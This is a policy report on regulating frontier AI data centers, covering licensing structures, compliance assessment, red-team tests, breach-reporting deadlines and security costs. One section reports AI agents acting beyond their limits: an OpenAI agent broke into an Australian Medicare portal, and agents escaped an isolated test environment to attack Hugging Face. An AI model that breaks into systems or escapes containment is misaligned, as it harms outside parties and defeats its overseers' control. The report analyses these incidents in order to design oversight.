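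Confidential computing deliberately hides the tenant's work from the cloud provider, but the provider can still observe power use, traffic volumes and the network exit. It can therefore be responsible for containing a harmful program, while the developer is responsible for what the program does. The developer should show its code approvals and internal logs to the regulator's assessor rather than to the provider.

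### Three legal designs and one breach

Suppose the building owner pays a small firm to maintain the badge system. Someone steals the firm's login, uses it to issue a valid badge and enters the hall at night. The intruder attaches a device to one management-plane segment, which connects to 125 servers. A training run is under way with confidential mode off, so those servers hold readable weights. The cloud provider finds the device nine hours later.

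| | One licensee answerable for everything | A license for each company | One licensee, with duties passed down by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the badge firm beforehand? | The licensee, if the owner allows it | The owner, under its license | The owner, under its lease |
| Whom can the regulator order to cut off the stolen login? | The licensee, which has to ask the owner | The owner | The licensee, which can enforce the lease |
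| Whom can the regulator penalize? | The licensee | Any company that broke its own conditions | The licensee, which can then sue the owner |

Under the first design, the regulator holds one company responsible. That company can't excuse itself by blaming a landlord, so it has a strong reason to check everyone else. But if the licensee is the developer, it has no contract with the owner and may be punished for security failures in parts of the building it had no right to inspect. The lease for a new facility can grant the developer inspection rights, but the lease for an existing one may have many years left to run.

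Separate licenses let the regulator get the badge records directly from the owner. Singapore's law comes close to this for owners and large cloud providers. The danger is that all three companies may have followed their own rules, but none had to make sure that their security measures worked together. The owner hired an approved firm, the provider's door opened to a valid badge, and the developer's keys went only to registered servers.

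Contracts can impose duties on small firms that no regulator would want to license. In the example, the duties have to pass from the cloud provider to the owner and then to the badge firm, and each contract may weaken them. The badge firm might limit its liability to a year's fees. If those fees were $200,000, they would equal one hour's rent for the whole cluster at the price assumed earlier.

### Defense contractors and nuclear plants

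The US Defense Department approves contractors and subcontractors separately and sets their security duties by contract. Any company that needs classified information, including a subcontractor, must have its own facility clearance. The main contractor gives each such subcontractor a written specification of its security duties. For sensitive unclassified information, the main contractor must copy the department's security clause into the relevant subcontracts. Under a certification program that began appearing in contracts in November 2025, the main contractor must also confirm that a subcontractor has the required cybersecurity status before hiring it.

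These duties mostly apply to firms that receive the information, so they might not bind a firm that runs the badge system but never receives any. A frontier license should instead cover any firm whose access could help someone reach the model weights or disrupt a training run.

Nuclear licenses name both the owners and the operator. The four owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia hold its license jointly with Southern Nuclear, but only Southern Nuclear may operate the reactors. This arrangement gives the regulator authority over every owner while keeping one company clearly in charge.

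That company is also responsible for its contractors. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. They worked for a contractor, Wackenhut, but the NRC proposed a $65,000 fine for Exelon, the plant's operator. Exelon dropped Wackenhut and employed the guards itself. A regulator that holds one company responsible still has to investigate problems itself. The NRC had received a written warning months earlier and passed it to Exelon, which failed to confirm the problem.

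### Who should hold the license

A frontier license could follow the nuclear design, with the company that controls the management plane as the main licensee. That would be Google at its own sites, Amazon in Indiana, Oracle in Abilene and the cloud provider in the example, which is already accountable for five of the seven duties in the matrix. A condition might read:

The company that controls the management plane holds the license. It is responsible for every security duty that the approved matrix doesn't assign to another company, and for making the separate protections work together. The building owner and the developer answer directly to the regulator for the duties assigned to them. No outside firm may have access to the site or its systems until it accepts the regulator's right to inspect it and to end that access.

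After the badge breach, the regulator could order the owner to disable the stolen login and hand over the records that night. The cloud provider would have to explain why a stranger with a new badge could enter the hall unescorted and why the device went unnoticed for nine hours. The developer would stop releasing keys to the affected servers and restart those servers.

The main objection is that a cloud provider may be reluctant to confront a tenant that pays for the whole site. Placing duties directly on the developer reduces this problem, because the regulator can enforce them without the provider. The provider should also be able to report the tenant's violations without breaching their confidentiality agreement.

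The cloud provider may not have signed a lease when construction starts, so the owner should apply for approval of the building and the provider for the operating license. Any later change of operator should require the regulator's consent, as it does at a nuclear plant. Otherwise, if the provider went bankrupt, a lender could take possession of the servers while they still held a customer's model weights.

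## Assessing and certifying compliance

A license condition can make the cloud provider accountable for BMC firmware, but someone still has to check whether the firmware is safe. The provider could check its own work, hire a private assessor or let government inspectors in. The US Defense Department uses all three methods in its program for checking contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), so the program is a good starting point for a drafter. It is also a warning, because in July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to become a general requirement.

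### The three levels of CMMC

CMMC mainly checks whether contractors follow security rules that were already in their contracts. The most important are the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a shorter relative of SP 800-53 for private companies that hold sensitive government information. As GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains, the level depends on the information a contract involves:

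| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at advanced hackers | The Defense Department, every three years |

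At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies, and a senior official signs the affirmation.

The rules let a company be certified before it meets every requirement. At Level 2, it starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet. If it scores at least 88 and nearly all the unmet requirements are worth one point, it can get a conditional certificate. It then has 180 days to carry out a written remediation plan, or the certificate expires. A frontier license could copy this, but not for any gap that exposes readable weights, because 180 days is half the year that the OC4 attacker in the sample threat statement has.

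The affirmation matters because a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money must pay triple damages under the False Claims Act. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and whistleblowers can sue and share the proceeds (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). In November 2026 the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments. The government didn't allege any particular breach (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls the settlement the largest so far under the Justice Department's cyber fraud initiative and notes that a whistleblower had sued first.

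A frontier regulator couldn't rely on this law, because a developer that trains a model for its own use doesn't bill the government. The licensing statute would need its own penalty for false affirmations, including reckless ones, and a reward for whistleblowers.

### From self-assessment to the 2026 pause

The Defense Department first required the 110 protections in 2016 and for years mostly took contractors' word that they had put them in place. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently apply them. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. A consultant later put the true score at −142, and in 2025 the company paid $4.6 million in a settlement.

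Honest companies also find it hard to assess themselves accurately. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's private assessors, admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap to their managers may be reporting their own failure. The organization has a stake in outside assessment, but it had little reason to invent a weakness in its own assessments.

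The department created CMMC in 2020, simplified it after contractors complained about its cost and complexity, and issued the final program rule in October 2024. Contracts began to require self-assessments on November 10, 2025. A second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have made private assessments a condition of many Level 2 contracts.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended that phase. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reports that the suspension also covers the government's own Level 3 assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, attributed the suspension to prohibitive costs and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses (Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The 110 requirements, self-assessments and yearly affirmations remain. The department also asked contractors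 how it could better use self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government.

More than half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But many complaints were about the cost of the protections themselves, such as software licenses and documentation, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports. It adds that a task force has discussed a narrower restart, but nobody has approved one. If the protections are the main expense, suspending the assessments saves contractors much less than it seems to and leaves the department without an independent check on most contractors. The phase was still on hold on November 18, when small contractors testified about it in Congress (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon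 to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

By August 2026, private assessors had issued CMMC Level 2 certificates to about 2,000 contractors. An industry executive quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) estimated that 100,000 companies need one. The number of certified assessors had grown from 633 in December 2025 to more than 1,100, working for over 110 firms. Each assessment needs at least three assessors, so there were enough for about 370 teams. Covering 100,000 companies every three years would take about 33,000 assessments a year, or about 90 per team. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

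Cost and capacity matter much less for a license that covers a few dozen large facilities, though its assessors would have to understand training clusters as well as hacking. The regulator should also vet assessors as strictly as privileged staff are vetted, because they learn where a facility is weakest. The Cyber AB complains that government background checks on CMMC assessors take months and wants to replace them with commercial checks. That may be reasonable for assessors of parts suppliers, but the time saved would not justify weaker vetting for a site that holds frontier weights.

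Like Guo and Tomlinson, Davies objects to checks that capture only one moment. CMMC adds to the problem because a certified company must pay for a complete new assessment after a significant change, which gives it a reason to put off improvements. The Cyber AB proposes "delta" assessments that cover only what changed, along with credit for continuous monitoring, and both would suit the example facility.

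### Who chooses and pays the assessor

| Scheme | Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 certificate | Accredited private firm | The contractor | The contractor |
| CMMC Level 3 | Defense Department | The department | The department |
| FedRAMP | Recognized private firm | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Nuclear plants | NRC inspectors | The NRC | The plant, through fees the NRC sets |

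CMMC requires private assessment firms to pass a government assessment at Level 2 themselves, and it bars anyone from certifying a company they recently helped to prepare. These are good safeguards, but the contractor still picks and pays the firm, and can pick a more lenient one next time. FedRAMP has the same weakness. A nuclear plant also pays for its inspections, but it can't switch to another regulator.

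Nobody appears to have measured how lenient CMMC or FedRAMP assessors are. The best evidence on whether assessors go easy on clients who pay them comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about network security.

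Hackers have broken into certified systems too. The retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. In 2023 hackers linked to China read officials' email at the State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud, which had FedRAMP authorization. A federal review board called that intrusion preventable. These cases show that a certificate is weak evidence that a system can withstand a capable attacker, though they don't show that certified firms suffer more breaches than others or that the assessors were careless.

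The Cyber AB argues that the government could never inspect the whole defense industry itself. A frontier regulator might manage it. If an assessment takes ten people ten weeks, fifty facilities a year would need 5,000 weeks of work, or about 115 full-time inspectors. The government would have trouble hiring that many, since AI companies pay the same specialists much more. A mixed arrangement is more practical:

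The regulator chooses the assessors and pays them from a fee on all licensees. Nobody may assess a facility that they or their employer advised, guarded or supplied in the past three years. Government inspectors repeat part of at least one assessment in five, without telling the original assessors which part.

### Red teams and mock attacks

A penetration test looks for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team instead pursues a goal, such as reaching the weights, and usually doesn't warn the defenders, so it also tests whether they notice. CMMC Level 2 requires neither, but The Cyber AB wants the department to add such tests.

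A simulated attack can reveal weaknesses that a review of controls misses. In 2022, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent a red team to attack a large infrastructure operator at the operator's request. The team moved between several sites and got close to the operator's most sensitive systems, although an extra login check kept it out of one of those systems. CISA considered the operator's security mature, but the operator's staff never detected the team, even when it deliberately tried to trigger a response. European Union rules already require important banks to undergo similar tests on their live systems, normally every three years.

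Nuclear plants test their guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach enough vital equipment to damage the reactor. In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. Congressional auditors still concluded in 2003 that the exercises had been too easy. Plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, while the attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons.

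The NRC then introduced a better-trained attack force and more realistic equipment. But the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to supply the attackers, and Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants. The NRC now publishes yearly totals of exercises and findings but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how close a plant came to failing.

Guards can also cheat. Before a 2003 exercise at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. The Energy Department's inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable. An AI regulator should therefore choose the testers itself, keep the scenario from everyone who will respond to it, and compare staffing on the day of the test with staffing on ordinary days.

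### A ten-week assessment

Suppose that ten assessors examine the example facility, and that the first four weeks go well for the cloud provider:

| Week | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Documents:** Compare the security plan, network map and contracts with the license | All in order |
| 2 | **Interviews:** Ask each shift who may stop a training run | One night supervisor names a manager who is asleep at that hour |
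| 3 | **Automated evidence:** Read the firmware report for the BMCs | 100 percent run an approved version |
| 4 | **Sampling:** Inspect 299 servers from a random list | No violations |
| 5–10 | **Live test:** Attack from one administrator's account | The testers take over eight servers that hold readable weights |

The facility passed on paper because every document was accurate when written. Four months earlier, the manufacturer had warned of a serious flaw in the BMC firmware. The provider updated 12,380 servers within 24 hours. The other 120 were a different model that had no update, so the provider disconnected their BMCs, as the license allows, and set the reporting software to exclude those servers. Technicians later reconnected eight of the BMCs to restart frozen servers, then forgot about them. The software kept reporting that 100 percent of the servers were safe because it counted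 only the 12,380 that had been updated.

Sampling was unlikely to catch this, because a random sample of 299 from all 12,500 servers has only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. The assessors could have found the problem in minutes by comparing the total in the firmware report with the developer's register of servers, which lists 12,500. A license should require such comparisons between records kept by different companies, since one company's mistake is less likely to appear in both.

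The regulator then sets a deadline for each finding. The provider has to disconnect the eight BMCs that day and restart the servers from clean software before they rejoin the training run. It has 14 days to correct the firmware report and put someone with authority to stop a run on every shift. Within 60 days, a different team repeats the live test without warning, from a different account.

The penalty for a second failure should be one the regulator is willing to impose. Shutting down the facility would waste $4.8 million a day at the rental price assumed earlier, and a regulator might hesitate to do that over eight servers. It could instead let the current training run finish but forbid a new one until the facility passes. The facility should also send the regulator its firmware totals every day from then on, so that a forgotten BMC doesn't go unnoticed for a year until the next assessment.

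### Audits of AI developers

Three American initiatives would bring outside auditors to AI companies, but none of them appears to require an assessment of a data center.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers, comes closest. An auditor could examine how a developer protects its weights, as far as the developer's own safety plan covers this. The law places its duties on the developer, so the auditor couldn't insist on inspecting the example facility's doors or management plane.

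California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. A frontier regulator could use a similar registry to build its pool of assessors, though enrollment wouldn't show that an auditor can test a training cluster.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has the weakest legal force. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would face no legal penalty under it.

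Assessors for a facility license could still use these audits. If an SB 315 auditor had already tested how the developer stores its keys and approves code, the assessors could rely on that work instead of repeating it. They would first need to see the test results as well as the auditor's conclusion, and to know who chose the auditor.

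## Reporting security breaches to the regulator

Assessors would spend ten weeks a year at the example facility. For the other 42, the regulator depends on the companies to report what goes wrong, and a company that has just lost its model has reasons to keep quiet. A reporting duty therefore has to define which events must be reported, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and what the report contains. It also has to settle who receives the report, who else may see it, and how the law protects whoever files it.

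An early report lets the regulator warn other facilities that use the same equipment, ask intelligence agencies who is responsible, and make sure nobody erases the evidence. These steps become less useful each day the report is delayed.

### Four kinds of event

| Event | At the example facility |
|---|---|
| Confirmed theft | Logs show that readable weights left through the network exit |
| Suspected theft | Outgoing traffic ran above normal for two nights, and nobody can explain it |
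| Failed safeguard, no known intruder | Eight BMCs stayed connected although their firmware had a serious known flaw |
| Near miss | A custodian asks to copy the weights without a good reason, and the second approver refuses |

A duty to report only confirmed thefts would miss the most capable attackers, who erase their traces. A company might take months to confirm such a theft, or never confirm it. Companies should also report failed safeguards, even when they know of no intruder, because an intruder may have gone unrecorded.

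American state laws are much narrower. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both count the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied the example model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft to either state.

Near misses do the company no harm and show what attackers are trying. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share them as well as actual incidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly have a separate body collect reports of near misses, remove the company names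 and circulate the reports.

### Existing deadlines

| Rule | What triggers it | Clock starts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | Reasonable belief; payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | Final rule under White House review in mid-November 2026 |
| US defense contracts | Cyber incidents affecting protected defense information | Discovery | 72 hours | In force |
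| US nuclear plants | Cyberattacks on safety, security or emergency systems | Discovery | 1, 4 or 8 hours, by severity | Adopted in 2015 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force from January 1, 2027 |
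| EU NIS2 directive | Significant incidents at cloud and data center companies, among others | Awareness | 24-hour warning; 72-hour notification; final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Significant incidents, including at data centers | Awareness | 24-hour notice; 72-hour report | Terms as introduced in November 2025 |

CISA, the agency responsible for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still pending on November 11. It is expected to take effect early in 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). IAPS wants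 the government to ensure the rule covers AI data centers. Even then, the reports would go to CISA, so a licensing authority would need its own reporting requirement or a guaranteed copy of each report.

The nuclear rule is the best model because its deadlines depend on how serious the event is. A plant has one hour to report an attack that harmed a vital function, and four hours if the attack could have done so or if the suspect has authorized access. It has eight hours to report signs that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack. It doesn't have to report ordinary weaknesses, but must record them in its own files within 24 hours. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its rules by November 2026, so a drafter should check the current wording before copying it.

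The British bill would cover data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company uses the center only for itself. Unlike Singapore's law, it would therefore cover a developer that trained its own models in its own data center. Parliament may have amended these terms since the bill was introduced.

### When the clock starts

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many hours it allows. If the clock starts when a company determines that a theft has occurred, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. New York mostly prevents this by also starting the clock when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a theft has occurred. Lawyers can still argue about what was reasonable, so a license should add a mechanical trigger, such as treating an alarm that staff can't explain within four hours as a suspected theft.

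The thief in the network section needs about nine days to send compressed weights out under the facility's cap on outgoing data. If the licensee notices on day 3, a 72-hour deadline means the regulator hears by day 6, when a third of the weights are still inside. Under California's 15-day deadline, the regulator might not hear until day 18, nine days after the thief has finished. The licensee should cut the connection as soon as it notices the theft, but it may have found only one of the thief's routes.

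OpenAI's 2023 breach shows why the duty to report shouldn't depend on who the attacker seems to be. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an online forum where employees discussed their work, but not the systems that held the company's models. According to IAPS, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. That judgment may have been right, but a private company is badly placed to make it, and the agencies that could have checked it weren't told.

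A facility license might not have covered this breach anyway, because the forum wasn't part of a data center. The duty to report should therefore extend to the theft of information that would help someone attack the facility, such as network maps or lists of custodians, wherever the company keeps it.

### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent activity. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

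Of the 84 days reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and 29 passed afterward. A deadline of 72 hours after OpenAI recorded the incident would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, to August 15. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 55 days. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for this kind of conduct, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

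The government lost time too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. If a regulator demands notice within hours, the law should require it to answer the telephone at night.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. In its first public statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and containing the agent. A reporting period that began when OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role would have started four days after the attack became public.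 Licensees should therefore have to check their own logs when the regulator circulates a description of an attack elsewhere.

### Breaches of the facility and harm from inside it

A breach of the facility threatens the licensee's own models and machines, whereas in the Medicare case a system running on a developer's machines harmed someone else. One argument for covering both with a single rule is that nobody may know in the first hour which has happened. Strange outgoing traffic, for example, could be an attacker stealing model weights or an agent attacking a third party.

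After that hour, facility breaches and attacks by an agent need different treatment. The cloud provider knows what happened to the network, but only the developer can explain what its agent was doing. Keeping a facility breach secret protects the victim while staff fix the vulnerability, whereas keeping an agent's attack secret prevents the victim from fixing theirs. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's framework, published on September 16, puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track," with an initial notice "as soon as possible." That phrase is too weak for a legal duty. The developer should have to tell the victim within 24 hours, through a contact that someone monitors.

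A facility license also can't cover every harmful agent, because an agent can run on a few rented servers, far below any licensing threshold. A law on developers should cover harm to outsiders wherever the agent runs, and define that harm by what the system did. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a German wiki filled with agents' material fits neither category cleanly.

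There should be two reporting rules, one for failed safeguards at a licensed facility and one for attacks on outsiders, with a single telephone number for both. The license should cover an agent only when it crosses a boundary that the license protects, for example by getting past the network exit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped an isolated test environment. At a licensed facility, the same event would be both a failed safeguard and an attack on an outsider, so one call should start the reporting period under both rules.

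### A staged duty for the example facility

The cloud provider should report, because it is the main licensee and runs the control room that receives all three companies' alarms. A condition might read:

The cloud provider must telephone the regulator's duty officer by the deadline for a first notice and confirm the call in writing without using the affected network. An alarm counts as suspected theft or tampering if staff have not found a harmless cause within four hours. The building owner and the developer must supply the facts they hold. Either must report directly to the regulator if the cloud provider misses a deadline or employs a suspect.

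| Event | First notice | Updates | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft or tampering | 1 hour | Every 24 hours until contained | 30 days after containment |
| Suspected theft or tampering | 4 hours | At 24 and 72 hours, then weekly | 30 days after staff confirm it or rule it out |
| Failed safeguard that exposed readable weights or keys | 24 hours | At 72 hours, with the results of a log search | 30 days after repair |
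| Near miss | 7 days | None | Only if the regulator asks |

A licensee would report an unexplained alarm to the regulator within eight hours, including the four hours allowed for finding a harmless cause. In eight hours, a thief could send out about 4 percent of the compressed model weights. The licensee would record smaller faults, such as a broken camera, in a log that the regulator can read.

The first notice should be short enough to give by telephone. It should cover what happened, which weights or systems it affects, whether it is still going on, what staff have done and whom to call. The state forms require little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough for a first notice but not for an update. Updates could follow CISA's new form, which records whether an incident involved malware,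 social engineering, hacking or an insider and describes the attacker's behavior in standard terms. CISA uses this information to connect attacks that look unrelated.

Restarting a server during containment wipes its memory, which can destroy evidence. Before any restart, staff should copy the memory of at least one affected server, if they can do so without leaving the thief connected. The copy may contain readable weights, so it should be stored in the accredited inner zone.

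The regulator can test whether licensees report breaches without running a separate exercise. Its testers already try four times a year to move a dummy file out of the facility, and staff who don't know it is a test should call the duty officer. If they stop the transfer but never call, the licensee passes the security test but fails the reporting test.

The law must also protect individuals who report. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks or violations. The RAISE Act has no such provision, according to Mondaq. SB 53 wouldn't protect a guard who works for the building owner, so the license should extend its protection to everyone who works at the site, including contractors' staff.

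### Too many reports

Companies have complained about CIRCIA's scope, cost and overlap with other rules. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. With only fifty licensed facilities, the number of reports depends mainly on how well staff screen alarms. If each site has 40 security alarms a day and staff explain 99 percent of them within four hours, the regulator receives 20 calls a day. If they explain only 95 percent, it receives 100. A small office could handle 20 calls, but 100 would probably make the serious ones hard to spot. The regulator should adjust the four-hour trigger after the first year and shouldn't penalize honest false alarms.

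The complaint that reporting rules overlap has more merit. One theft could require separate reports to CISA, New York and the Defense Department, plus a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of the company determining that the theft is material, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes. CIRCIA makes exceptions for reports to agencies that share information with CISA, and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if the developer sends it a copy. A license should do the same, with the shortest deadline applying to the first notice.

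### Leaks from the regulator

A foreign intelligence service that obtained the regulator's breach reports would learn which attacks had worked. In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system that chemical plants had used to file their security plans with the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found no evidence that they had taken any data, but warned that they might have had access to the plans.

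Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't protect the reports from hackers. The regulator should therefore keep only the information it needs to act on. Detailed logs and network maps can stay at the facility, where inspectors can read them, and the written notice can omit the exact flaw until staff have repaired it.

The regulator should send all licensees a technical description of any attack that could be repeated elsewhere, within a day of the attack and without naming the victim. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents within days of Hugging Face's public disclosure, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had told only a regulator that kept the report secret.

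### Lawsuits and penalties

A company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "only one of 80 known incidents," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. If any of those incidents became known through OpenAI's own disclosures, other companies may see a reason to disclose less.

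Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), plaintiffs generally can't use a report as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts if they obtain them another way. A statute should give the same protection to reports made under a frontier license, because older protections for sharing threat information may not last. Congress had renewed those only through September 30, 2026.

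The protection shouldn't excuse the security failure. The regulator could reduce the fine for a missing safeguard if the licensee reported it on time, and impose a much larger fine for hiding it. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, which equals five hours' rent for the example cluster at the price assumed earlier. A company that feared losing customers over a stolen model could easily decide to pay that rather than report the theft.

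## What high security costs and who should pay

No official or research body appears to have published the cost of bringing a large AI data center to SL3, SL4 or SL5. The closest figure is Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding," which doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of chips. Drafters therefore have to estimate the cost from other kinds of buildings and programs.

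### Published figures

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for building a SCIF. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 and says that smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Prices are high partly because everyone on the build must be a US citizen and someone has to oversee security throughout.

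The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adds a factor for each security feature, with separate factors for construction and security labor. A regulator could ask applicants for estimates in the same form to see how much each license condition adds to the cost.

Security measures can cost far more than the assessment that checks them. The Defense Department estimated that a private CMMC Level 2 assessment would cost a larger company about $118,000. According to DefenseScoop, the department didn't count the cost of the Level 1 and 2 protections because earlier rules already required them. It did count the 24 extra requirements at Level 3, which it estimated would cost a larger company about $21 million to set up and $4 million a year afterward.

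The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, says US nuclear plants spent more than $2 billion on extra security in the years after September 11, 2001, or roughly $30 million a site. The American Security Project estimates that US AI infrastructure needs $2 billion of extra cyber and physical defenses by 2030. It bases this estimate on a property adviser's price guide, so the figure deserves little weight.

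Nobody seems to have published the total cost of security equipment, such as key servers, encryptors and data diodes, for a frontier cluster, or measured how much strict security slows research. The table applies the available figures to the example facility and fills some gaps with assumptions. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the facility earns $4.8 million a day, or $1.75 billion a year.

| Kind of cost | Assumption | Cost |
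|---|---|---|
| Construction, inner zone only | 10,000 square feet at $1,000 | $10 million once |
| Construction, whole hall | 300,000 square feet at $500 | $150 million once |
| Security equipment | No published total | Unknown |
| Staff | 17 guards and 2 escorts at $150,000 each | $2.9 million a year |
| Certification | Ten assessors for ten weeks at $10,000 a week each | $1 million a year |
| Lost computing speed | Confidential mode slows every accelerator by 3% | $53 million a year |
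| Slower research | The cluster waits for approvals 2% of the time | $35 million a year |
| Late opening | Three months' rent | $437 million once |

Lost speed costs more than ten times as much as the guards, escorts and assessors combined. In some tests, older chips lost 15 percent or more of their speed, which would cost the example facility at least $263 million a year. The rental price may also understate the cost of slower research. If the best closed models are four months ahead of open ones, a two-week delay uses up an eighth of that lead.

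### Security as a share of capital

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including the yearly share of its construction and equipment. It converts capital into yearly costs at 24 percent for servers and networks and 13 percent for buildings. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that computing equipment makes up about 70 percent of capital in Epoch's breakdown. The average rate is then:

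0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 13% = 20.7%

Dividing $8.5 million by 20.7 percent gives about $41 million of capital per megawatt, or $41 billion per gigawatt. This is slightly too high, because the $8.5 million a year also includes electricity and other running costs. McKinsey's forecast of $5.2 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure, spread over the roughly 125 gigawatts of new capacity it expected by 2030, gives a similar figure of $42 billion per gigawatt.

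At a rounded $40 billion per gigawatt, the 200 MW example costs $8 billion. The total would be closer to $7 billion if we counted only the power that reaches the computing equipment, as Epoch does.

| Security budget | Cost | Equivalent in lost rent | Added to the $2 hourly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of capital | $80 million | 17 days | 2 cents |
| 5% of capital | $400 million | 83 days | 11 cents |
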